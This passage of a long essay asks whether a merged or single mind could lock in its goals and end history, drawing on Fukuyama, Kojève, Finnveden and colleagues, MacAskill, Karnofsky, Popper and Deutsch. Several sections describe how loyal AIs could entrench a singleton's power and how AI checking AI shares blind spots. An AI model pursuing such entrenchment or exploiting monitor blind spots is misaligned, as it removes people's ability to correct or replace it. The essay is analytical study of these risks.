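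Taken literally, Fukuyama's two claims conflict for a society whose members stop dying but keep inventing. Its politics would keep changing according to the claim about technology, but not according to the claim about generations. Perhaps he means that inventions create new conditions, and that only people who grow up in those conditions will build a new politics. If so, a merged mind might have plenty of inventions and nobody young enough to respond to them.

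Fukuyama's evidence about generations is weak. It consists mostly of dictators, who had police forces to keep them in office, and an old joke that economics advances one funeral at a time. People do change their politics within a lifetime, as Fukuyama himself did in his early fifties when he broke with his neoconservative friends over the Iraq war. It also matters why older people become set in their ways. If the cause is an ageing brain, software could avoid it. If the cause is that early experience shapes everything a person learns later, a merged mind could have the same problem for as long as it lasted.

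Fukuyama stands by the correction. In another 2026 conversation in Mounk's *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, he said that technology "was always at the core" of his account of history. He now worries that AI will concentrate wealth in a few companies that governments can't control. He also still holds his view of longevity, which Hanania (2026), in *Cosplaying as the Last Man*, disputed with him in November. Hanania argued that the benefits of ending disease and death are so great that people should find other ways to handle the side effects.

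In an interview with Prospect about his 2026 memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, Fukuyama offered a newer idea, that the end of history might be "a sort of cyclical thing". On this view, people who have lived under a dictatorship value liberal democracy, but their grandchildren, who have no such memory, experiment with something else, find out how bad it is and come back. He mentioned Poland, where young people can now imagine that Brussels is the real dictatorship.

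This cycle depends on people dying and taking their memories with them. A pooled mind would keep the memories of everyone who had joined it, including those who had lived under dictators. If those memories stayed as vivid as they were for the people who first had them, the mind would not need to relearn the lesson, and the cycle would stop. The mind would also remember what people had hated about every other system, including democracy, so the cycle might not stop at the right one.

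### The two motors after a merger

Neither Kojève nor Fukuyama worked out how a merger would affect the two motors of history, so the account below is reconstructed from what they wrote about separate people.

Linked minds would keep both motors of history, because they could still lose an arms race and still resent anyone who looked down on them. They might also get bored. At the end of his 1989 essay, which the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History’s End?* quotes, Fukuyama wrote that "centuries of boredom" might get history started again. Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026) relates this to his later claim that people who have no just cause to fight for will fight against the just cause that has already won. Fukuyama told Walker that Hegel, unlike Kojève, was probably right to expect wars even after the end of history. If linked minds kept this part of human nature,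 fast communication alone would not make them peaceful.

In a pooled mind, the struggle for recognition would depend on whether its streams of attention still cared about themselves. Mounk and Fukuyama discuss experiments in which one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many people turn down ten dollars out of a hundred because they find the offer humiliating. A stream of attention might react the same way if the others gave it less computing power than they gave themselves. But if all the streams wanted the same thing, an unequal split would offend none of them. The copies in Shulman's superorganisms, who accept deletion for the sake of the group, would have given up the struggle for recognition in this way.

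On Kojève's account, a single mind would lose this motor completely, because recognition has to come from somebody else. It could make admirers, but their praise would be worth as little to it as the slave's was to the master. Praise would count only if the admirer were free to withhold it, and then there would be two minds again. A single mind that still wanted recognition would therefore have a reason to split, and would fail Fukuyama's test because its own order left a deep need unmet. It could pass the test by removing the need, but it would then be perfectly satisfied only because it had changed its nature to fit the order.

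Hegel's own theory leaves more room for a single mind to have a history than Kojève's version does. For Hegel, history is thought trying to understand itself, and it moves forward when people find that their order contradicts itself. This does not obviously require a second person. Sotala and Valpola's fused pair, who behave like one indecisive individual, might discover that two of their shared principles conflict and have to work out a third. That would be a kind of history within one mind, though a much quieter one. The mind could also leave the contradiction unresolved, since nobody else would suffer from it and object.

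Science drives history partly through rivalry. In the past, rulers who disliked what gunpowder or factories would do to their societies often had to adopt them anyway, because their neighbours had. A single mind could run laboratories as well as anyone, but it would have no neighbours. It could discover a technology, see that using it would upset the existing order, and leave it unused. It would keep science but lose much of the pressure that has made science change politics.

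### Technology can also close the question

Fukuyama's correction defeats the argument that history can end because some order fits human nature and human nature never changes. If technology can change human nature, that fit may not last. But it doesn't follow that new technology must reopen the question of how to live and be governed.

His examples all come from societies with competing groups. Factories helped central governments, personal computers helped people outside them, and he expects AI to help the owners of large technology companies. A single mind contains no groups whose relative power an invention could change. An invention could still reopen the question by changing the mind itself, but the mind as it already is would have to decide to use it.

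Fukuyama accepts that such decisions matter. In his afterword he calls his view of history "only weakly deterministic" and writes that the future is "much more open" than technology and economics alone would suggest, because voters and leaders can choose how to deal with what science produces. A merger might leave only one mind to make those political choices.

Technology could make the end of history permanent. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who debated these ideas with Kojève, feared a world state whose ruler could use science to find and suppress independent thought as soon as it began. First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama* describes the result as a permanent despotism, in which politics would consist at best of assassinations and palace revolutions. Under a single mind, even those would be impossible because there would be no separate people to plot them.

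Fukuyama's own account of why past tyrannies failed makes this fear more serious. He told Walker that labour camps and propaganda failed in the end because human nature led people to resist them, and he worried that future rulers might breed or drug people to be more compliant. He said that history could not end because of the power to alter human nature, but the same power could remove the resistance that has reopened history before. In 1999 he wrote that people would be able to change their inherited behaviour "once and for all", which sounds as if no further change would follow.

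So the correction supports the reply from invention less than it appears to. It shows that an order won't necessarily last just because it suits people as they are now. A mind that controls its own nature might have other ways to make an order last. And if invention ever ended, at technological maturity, Fukuyama's condition for an end of history would be met anyway.

### Life after history

Kojève gave two accounts of what people would do after history. In the earlier one, they become contented animals again. *'Round Dusk* describes the activities left to them as play: sports, art, lovemaking and other things people enjoy for their own sake but that serve no larger historical purpose. The state would have no reason to care which of these people chose.

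Kojève changed his mind after visiting Japan in 1959. The country had gone about three centuries without a major civil war, and its upper classes had spent much of that time on Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging. He called this snobbery, by which he meant keeping to very demanding forms that serve no practical purpose. No other animal does this, so people could apparently stay human after history had ended. *Back to the end of history* treats Japanese snobbery as his alternative to a final return to animal life. When Walker brought up the Japanese example, Fukuyama said much of this had already arrived as video games, which give people an outlet for ambition without real consequences.

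In a passage quoted on LibraryThing's *Alexandre Kojève (1902–1968)*, Kojève has Hegel declare that there will never again be "anything new on earth". He more likely meant new principles for living together than new machines, because he went on saying that history was over even after television and the atomic bomb arrived.

On that reading, a mind could go on proving new theorems after history ended, much as the Japanese nobles went on arranging flowers. In 1989 Fukuyama similarly listed "the endless solving of technical problems" among the things that would replace ideological struggle. Ten years later he thought that science would prevent history from ending at all. By then he was thinking about technical problems like genome editing, which may change people themselves in a way that building a better washing machine does not.

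Kojève's theory is less convincing about the mind itself. According to *Romantic bureaucracy*, he held that people become conscious of themselves only when the world endangers their lives, so only a historical human being can have a self. On this view, a single mind with no enemies would be clever but not self-aware. This seems too strong, because supernovae and failing hardware could still threaten such a mind, and people remain self-aware when they are safe.

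Kojève's picture fits worst if the mind invents ways to change what it wants. Arranging flowers doesn't give people that power, but a mind that runs as software might well acquire it. The mind's life could go on as Kojève described unless it used the power, in which case it might begin to want things that its old way of life could not provide and would have to decide again how to live.

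## What it would mean for the future to be locked in

A mind that could rewrite its own goals might never want to. Whether its future is open depends on how one defines lock-in.

### Two definitions

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if it was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. They are most concerned with value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. It has to last at least millions of years to count, but need not be permanent.

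The uncertainty in this definition is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people. This observer could know an election result once the polls closed, but perhaps not a week earlier, so the definition separates an undecided future from one that is decided but that people don't know yet.

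In *The precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could be extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. He introduces lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

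Suppose a merged mind has the technical means to rewrite its goals, but its designers gave it a strong dislike of doing so. To apply Ord's definition, we have to decide whether this mind is able to change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition for this reason. By their definition, the mind's goals are locked in if it is very unlikely to change them, whether or not it could in principle. The philosopher William MacAskill takes the same view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that in some central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change their views but won't.

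As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, the definition does not distinguish between a ruler who locks in his first guess about how society should look and a society that has thought for centuries and remains willing to change its mind, but probably won't. A merged mind could be like either one, and many people who would fear the first kind would be content with the second.

A locked-in world can also be lively. MacAskill's example is a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust. Fukuyama's cycle, in which people abandon liberal democracy and later return to it, would be another if nothing ever broke it. Lock-in doesn't require unity either. If independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and could never again coordinate, Finnveden and colleagues would count that as lock-in, because it would settle that nobody will ever govern everyone.

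### Five possible futures

Finnveden and colleagues set out five claims about what could happen to intelligent life over the next millions or trillions of years:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Competition will spread intelligent life through the stars and make it evolve rapidly towards maximum reproduction.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
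- **D.** The choices of intelligent life will never become predictable. There will be no time at which anyone could foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years.
- **E.** Society could stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so the long run depends on what happens early on.

If A, B or C is true, the outcome is more or less settled already. Finnveden and colleagues argue for E, which says that important features are undecided now but could become decided fairly soon. They claim only that this kind of stability is possible, and they think someone could reasonably argue that the world will probably end up as A, B or C describes. They call D unlikely. Of the five, D is the closest to what the reply from invention needs, although the reply could work even if only some important choices stayed unpredictable.

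Their argument most relevant to D is about time. Suppose that each year a civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a state it can never leave. Its chance of staying out is 0.999999 for one year and about 37% for a million years (0.999999 to the power of a million). So there is a 63% chance that it has entered the state by then, and after five million years the chance is above 99%. A smaller yearly risk would only delay this.

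The yearly risk might not stay fixed, though. If it started at one in a million and halved every hundred thousand years, the chance of ever entering the permanent state would be only about 13%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that many stable states don't seem too unlikely today, so if they all became very unlikely permanently, the world would already have stabilised in at least one respect. On this argument, a future could stay as open as D describes only if something kept it that way.

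The calculation also assumes that the state is permanent. If a civilisation had a one-in-ten-million chance each year of getting out, it would move in and out of lock-in, spending about 91% of the very long run locked in. The same arithmetic applies to any arrangement that is supposed to last. A world order with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a million years. To be 99% likely to survive that long, it would need a yearly risk of about one in a hundred million. No human institution has shown nearly this much reliability, so the argument from time depends on whether AI could make one that reliable.

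These periods might be short in calendar time. If the risk depends on how much a society thinks and decides, minds running a thousand times faster than people would do a million years' worth of thinking and deciding in a thousand years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay on the gaps in his case that this may be the most important century in history, Karnofsky (2021) pointed out that digital people could experience a lot of time before 2100. He added that a society that opposes lock-in keeps getting new chances to change its mind, whereas one that favours lock-in might need only a few years to make itself last indefinitely.

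### How to keep a set of goals

Finnveden and colleagues propose a mechanism that begins with storage. Writing can preserve people's words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it. That mind might be an upload of a founder, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders how they would handle difficult cases. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them about the US Constitution. The goal preserved this way could be almost anything, such as making all future decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or revering a particular religion. A merged mind that ran as software could simply save a copy of itself on the day it formed.

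Next, the institution has to protect the stored mind from damage. Hardware makes occasional mistakes, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two err at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five, at least three must err at once, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each further pair of copies makes a wrong majority roughly thirty times rarer.

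In the online discussion of their work, Finnveden and colleagues estimated what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data intact for a billion years. They used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory and assumed that the system would reset every bit to the majority value once a day.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Any given bit has a 0.4% chance of having survived |
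| 3 | Almost every bit survives, but around a million are wrong |
| 5 | There is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

Keeping the whole system at five sites would also guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, but the data would then take up 25 times its original space. Storing everything a civilisation knew this way would be a heavy burden, while storing a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would be easy. The estimate assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

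Majority votes only remove errors that the copies make independently. It is reasonable to assume that stray bit flips are independent, but much less reasonable to assume this of errors of judgement, because copies of one mind have the same weaknesses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when AI is used to check AI, the two share blind spots and the check creates false confidence. If a tenth of each copy's errors in the example above came from a flaw they all share, the majority would be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies voted.

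### When the goals themselves drift

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but if the program learns, its goals can still change while it does so. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, protecting the file would be enough to preserve them. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this is true of organisms in general, which have no separate "value" module. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI's values might be spread out in the same way, in which case new experiences could occasionally shift them.

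Goals can also lose their meaning when the concepts they rely on change. Suppose a merged mind's founding goal is the survival of everyone who joined it. After a few centuries, it would have to decide what it means for a person to survive once her memories have mixed with those of a billion others. The founders may never have considered the question, so the mind might not find an answer even in a perfect copy of their goal.

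Finnveden and colleagues suggest dealing with drift by restarting minds from a saved state. When a hard question comes up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. Because the order of the evidence could affect a mind's answer, the institution could start many copies, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the question and vote. The other copies would outvote any that had drifted at random.

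Minds doing everyday work would often return to a state that others had thoroughly tested. Some jobs, such as research, may require years with a subject and so take too long for that. Copies who had spent much less time on the subject would therefore have to approve each of the researcher's new designs. If those copies heard a faithful summary of the researcher's plans and were certain that the plans broke a rule they had never wanted broken, they could treat this as a sign of drift. They would need to be very sure, because, as Finnveden and colleagues admit, a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

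These procedures were designed for institutions with many AIs, and they suit some kinds of merged mind better than others. Linked minds could check one another, but each would have to agree to a reset or be forced into one. A pooled mind could reset itself only by wiping some of its shared memory, which is the main thing its members gained by merging. A single mind would have to split into separate judges whenever it wanted a vote. If it deleted the judges soon afterwards, they would have little time to develop aims of their own, but it would still depend on them to remain a single mind.

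In the online discussion, one commenter described a failure that these checks might not catch. In the example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument relies on a reasoning flaw that is widespread among the civilisation's AIs, and the design produces something other than pleasure. The copies would vote for the design, and the civilisation would abandon its goal while believing it was pursuing that goal more efficiently.

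Finnveden and colleagues broadly agreed. They replied that any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values takes this risk, though it could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many minds review it. Their best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilisation would usually get such questions right. A civilisation could instead forbid anything resembling philosophy, but they thought this was a bad idea. The commenter doubted that a civilisation could stop philosophy without also stopping technology, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely.

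### Keeping rivals out

An institution with perfectly stable goals could still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suppose that it starts out with uncontested military and economic power, as a singleton would. It could then build enough loyal AIs to far outnumber everyone else. It would probably only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space it did not govern.

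Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. They threaten human civilisation mainly by raising enough dust to block the Sun for a few years, and an AI civilisation could prepare energy sources that don't need sunlight. Finnveden and colleagues see three main limits on how long such an institution could last: alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, and a universe-wide catastrophe. They think first contact with aliens is probably billions of years away.

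A singleton doesn't by itself lock in anything beyond its own existence. A world government could hold real elections forever, and MacAskill points out that even a global dictator might give up power or reconsider his values. But MacAskill thinks a dictator may well want to entrench his power, and is less likely to reflect at length because he never has to hear an opposing argument.

Lock-in doesn't need a singleton either. Two countries could agree a treaty and hand over their armies and police to AIs built to obey and enforce it, with each country inspecting the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country might use AI to make a threat it could never withdraw, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack however much harm that did to itself. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that everyone kept what they had. MacAskill thinks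 this could happen once people settle other stars. Whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might then hold most of the universe's resources indefinitely.

### What merger does to the old causes of change

Past regimes all changed or fell, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence about the future, because AGI could remove the causes. The effect of a merger on each cause they list, except new technology, would depend heavily on how complete the merger was.

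| Past cause of change | Linked minds | Pooled mind | Single mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | Continues, because the minds can threaten or impress one another | Ends only if everyone joins | Ends only if everyone joins |
| Ageing and death | Continues unless the members are uploads or medicine ends ageing | Members may die, but their memories remain | Ends if the mind can replace its failing parts |
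| Internal rebellion | Continues | Possible if streams of attention want different things, but hard to plan in secret | Nobody is left to rebel, though the mind's own goals may conflict |

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also destabilise a society by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If he is right, a merger that left out even a small community might not be safe from outside influence, because people far too weak to attack the merged mind could still make it doubt its choice.

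The evidence about ageing and death is mixed. Caplan thought that the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, found that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged. This counts against Fukuyama's argument about Castro and Franco, because it suggests that something else usually removes dictators before old age does. It is weaker evidence about a society in which everyone stops ageing at once, including the voters and the generals.

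Merger and immortality are also separate. People who joined through brain implants would still have bodies that could die, and an upload wouldn't age even if it never merged with anyone. A pooled mind would, however, keep the knowledge and perhaps the opinions of the dead in use.

Rebellions succeed either because the army and police change sides or because the rebels beat them. Finnveden and colleagues think that loyal AI would prevent the first and an overwhelming advantage in power would prevent the second. A pooled mind might not need either, because conspirators could not hide a plan in a shared memory. Members might still openly refuse to cooperate, and if enough of them did, the result would be more like a strike than a coup.

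### Stability through stagnation

A civilisation that was very afraid of drift could make the problem much easier by giving up progress. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it might do this in increasingly drastic steps. It would first keep its AIs away from any argument that had caused trouble, then stop philosophy altogether, and finally stop technological and social change, so that it never met a dilemma its founders hadn't considered. Its values might be incoherent, but nobody would examine them closely enough to find out.

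This possibility makes them especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years. They write that avoiding changes in its values seems "quite easy" if it doesn't mind giving up economic growth and new technology. But a civilisation that stopped too early might never learn to leave Earth, and would die when the Sun expanded. One commenter objected that if the only workable form of lock-in threw away 99% of the future's potential value, knowing that would be more important than knowing lock-in was feasible.

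Stagnation would be hard to maintain among rivals. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A mind that included everyone would have no such rivals, so it could give up new technology altogether. This is a serious problem for the reply from invention, because a merged mind could decide to stop inventing even if there is always more to invent.

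*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes a plurality of values as essential to keeping intelligence adaptive and robust in an unpredictable world. This is a reason to think that a mind with one fixed set of values would be fragile and would not last. That seems right for a mind that has to cope with unpredictable events. But a mind with no rivals could make its surroundings more predictable, and then it would have less to adapt to.

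### How likely is it?

Finnveden and colleagues call the parts of their argument about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less certain that anyone can give AI the intended goals or prevent those goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have thought of every cause of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they think their arguments support a probability of at least 20%.

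These estimates are about whether lock-in is possible. Most of the work behind them leaves open whether anyone would attempt it, though it does mention motives. Some past rulers wanted permanent influence. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, tried to replace Egypt's gods with the sun disc Aten, and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments. People with better aims might also want some permanence, such as a guarantee that nobody ever uses a weapon that could end civilisation.

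Their case is weaker for a mind made partly from people than for AI that engineers design from scratch. They point out that an upload would carry over human goals in great detail, but also the human tendency to drift. Copies of one person might even fight, because each would want its own happiness. Engineers might be able to edit these traits out, but a merger that kept its members recognisably human, as most of its advocates hope, would keep some of the instability too.

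All careful thinkers might also eventually reach similar moral conclusions, wherever they start. If so, nobody could lock in a wide range of different values without refusing to think about some questions. A merged mind that kept reflecting would then have a predictable future, but this would be because of claim C, and who had founded the mind would make little difference.

Karnofsky is more doubtful about lock-in. He agrees that technology could remove many causes of change, including death, natural disasters and the difficulty of keeping track of a large society. But he thinks competition between societies would be much harder to remove, because governments of digital people could still attack one another. He suggests it might end anyway if the first country to automate science gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, or if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy.

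Karnofsky thinks that if competition continued, the future might still be predictable in important ways, since the most productive and aggressive beings could end up filling most of the galaxy. He distinguishes this from "true dynamism", in which important events stay unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately protected diversity and even randomness. He is "far from confident" in all this. In the online discussion, Finnveden and colleagues agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in. This possibility matters most to the worry about merger if minds are only linked, or if several merged minds remain, because a single mind that included everyone would have ended the competition Karnofsky relies on.

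MacAskill is more worried than Karnofsky. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning that events which could easily have gone differently have effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future and change how good we should expect that future to be. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, as some of what is now undecided about how well things will go is settled, mostly by causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments for lasting effects surprisingly robust, but sees no evidence that anyone could predict whether those effects would be good or bad. That matters less for the worry about merger, which is about whether anything would change at all.

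MacAskill also explains how lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, then use those to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After seventeen periods they would have ruled for 1.3 million years. If each period had a 95% chance of success, they would have a 42% chance of lasting through all seventeen. If each had a 99% chance, they would have an 84% chance. A merged mind could follow the same path by repeatedly putting off the question of whether to change, without ever choosing permanence.

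A merged mind could also fix its beliefs and preferences early. MacAskill expects that digital people will be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and he imagines a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his faith. Someone could also choose preferences that he would then not want to change, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting that. If people remain separate, one person's choice of this kind leaves everyone else free to disagree, but in a merged mind it would bind everyone who had joined, including those who would have chosen differently on their own.

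## Why future inventions cannot be predicted

The reply from invention starts from the claim that nobody can predict future inventions. If that is true, a merged mind could preserve its founding goals perfectly and still not know what it would learn or build in the next century. The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known argument for this claim, directing it at Marxists and others who thought they knew where history was going.

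### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a scientist could work out its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface, where he wrote that his earlier criticisms had only shown this to be a poor method. He now thought he could refute it "for strictly logical reasons". The core of the refutation is short:

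1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, given the effects of vaccines and nuclear weapons. Popper defended the second by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict an invention in full, someone would have to work out how it operates, and would therefore have invented it. For example, anyone who had fully described the internet in 1957 would have invented it then.

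Popper accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, such as the predictions economists use to test their theories. He claimed to rule out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge affects them. So his argument rules out predicting a merged mind's politics only if new knowledge would affect its politics, which the reply has to establish separately.

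Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such things. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to. A student who had learned the whole course would still get full marks. The essay grants that people will probably go on discovering things nobody anticipated, but bases this on experience rather than logic.

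The objection is more serious for a merged mind than for us, because the experience behind the bet comes only from humans. A mind that had already discovered everything would be like the student who knew the whole course. Popper's wording allows for this, since he makes his conclusion conditional on there being "such a thing as growing human knowledge".

People can also foresee an invention without knowing how to build it, as some did with television early in the twentieth century. Popper's argument is strong against predicting how an invention will work, but much weaker against predicting that somebody will eventually make a device that does a certain job.

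### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). One of his examples, which he repeated to Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, is a forecast of energy supplies made in 1900. Radioactivity had only just been discovered, and nobody knew it could produce energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. If someone had told him about it, he might have predicted that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would have been wrong again, because he could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

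Deutsch doesn't think anyone can identify a part of the future that new knowledge will never affect. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, but only by assuming that nobody will learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. He still counts this as a legitimate prediction, because it follows from a good explanation and moving Mars would take an extreme change in human circumstances. He calls it prophecy when someone claims to know what nobody can know yet.

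Deutsch also makes the stronger claim that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. His example, as reported in noah's notes (a reader's online notes on the book), is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that the chance of anyone replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory soon proved him wrong. On Deutsch's account, Michelson had never conceived of these theories, so he could not have judged how likely they were.

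Commenters on *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion of a talk he gave in 2011, disagreed. One pointed out that if you must bet on an event but can choose your side, there will be odds at which you switch sides, and those odds amount to a probability. Another said that a forecaster can reserve some probability for discoveries nobody has thought of. Michelson would have been wise to do this. But neither point shows that the resulting numbers would be any good, and reserving probability for the unknown would have given Michelson no information about relativity.

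The dispute affects both sides of the debate about merger. Deutsch told Walker that it was a mistake to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, as Ord does in *The Precipice*, unless a good explanation supplies the number, as it does for some asteroids. For the same reason, he would presumably reject Finnveden and colleagues' estimates of how likely a stable society is. But this objection would also rule out calling lock-in unlikely, so it doesn't strengthen the reply from invention.

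Deutsch's argument, like Popper's, applies only while knowledge is growing. He said that people in a static society could correctly predict that their great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases, until something destroyed the society. A merged mind that gave up inventing would be predictable in the same way. The blog Psybertron quotes Deutsch as calling unpredictability "a necessary condition for the unlimited growth" of knowledge. It isn't a sufficient condition, because the last invention anyone ever made could be as unpredictable as the first.

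### Predicting oneself

Popper also said he had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. This version is the most relevant to a single mind that includes everyone, because nobody would be outside it to predict its results.

A simple machine shows how self-prediction can fail. It has a lamp and a slot for a card that predicts whether the lamp will be on or off. The machine turns the lamp off if the card reads "on" and turns it on if the card reads "off", so the card is always wrong. Yet someone who knows how the machine works can predict the lamp perfectly, as long as they don't put the prediction on the card. The machine is deterministic, so the failure doesn't depend on chance or free will. It requires only that an agent receive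 the prediction before acting and then do the opposite.

Most agents aren't like that. Someone who predicts that she will have coffee tomorrow is usually right. A prediction can even come true when people react against it. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate has *p*% support, some of her supporters relax, and she gets (60 − 0.2*p*)% of the vote. If the pollster announces 60%, she gets 48%, but if he announces 50%, she gets exactly 50%. As long as the vote changes with the announcement without sudden jumps, at least one possible announcement would come true. The lamp has no such announcement because it can only jump between on and off.

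Linked minds could predict one another and keep the predictions secret. This would be harder in a pooled mind, because a prediction in the shared memory would be open to every stream of attention. The pooled mind would have to wall off part of itself, or have a copy make the prediction and not look at the result. But a mind has no obvious reason to defy its own predictions, and one that wanted to keep its goals would have a good reason to fulfil them. The lamp therefore shows only that a mind can't be guaranteed to predict all its choices, and such a mind might still be able to predict the important ones.

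In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing used a similar trick on what is now called the halting problem. He asked whether one program could examine any other program and correctly determine whether it would eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that feeds its own code to the checker, then runs forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the result to almost any question about what programs will do, such as whether they will ever produce a particular output.

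These theorems are about a method that has to work for every possible program. A merged mind would only need to predict one program, itself, and programmers often prove that a particular program will stop. The theorems also allow programs unlimited memory, which no physical mind has. A machine with fixed memory and no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. A large enough outside computer could in principle wait to see which happens, but in practice this is hopeless, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

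A version of the argument with a time limit is closer to a real mind's situation. If a predictor must answer within an hour, a program can run the predictor on its own code for that hour and then do the opposite of what was predicted. So no predictor with a deadline can be right about every program that has slightly longer to run. Again, this rules out a perfect predictor but leaves open how well a mind could predict itself on the questions it cares about.

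The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram makes a different kind of claim, that some processes, which he calls computationally irreducible, can be known only by running them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives an example of a process that does have a shortcut. A coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without following each turn. A forecaster has no such shortcut for an irreducible process and has to follow every step.

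Wolfram supported his claim largely with experiments on very simple programs, and it isn't a theorem about minds. Invention is plausibly irreducible, since a shortcut to an idea would itself be a way of having the idea. But a process whose details are irreducible can still be predictable in outline. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems by ignoring the small-scale details. Likewise, it might be easy to foresee that a merged mind would still be looking after its members, even though nobody could list its future theorems.

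A mind that ran as software could also try to predict its own inventions by running a copy of itself a thousand times faster. In an hour, the copy would do about six weeks of the original's thinking, but without anything the original would learn from the outside world in that time. If the copy designed a new engine, the mind would then have the engine six weeks early. Popper's point about the internet applies here too. The copy would be more useful for predicting decisions. It could report that in six weeks the mind would still refuse to change its goals, and the mind could hear this without wanting to prove it wrong.

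### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that the world would pass beyond our understanding once such minds existed.

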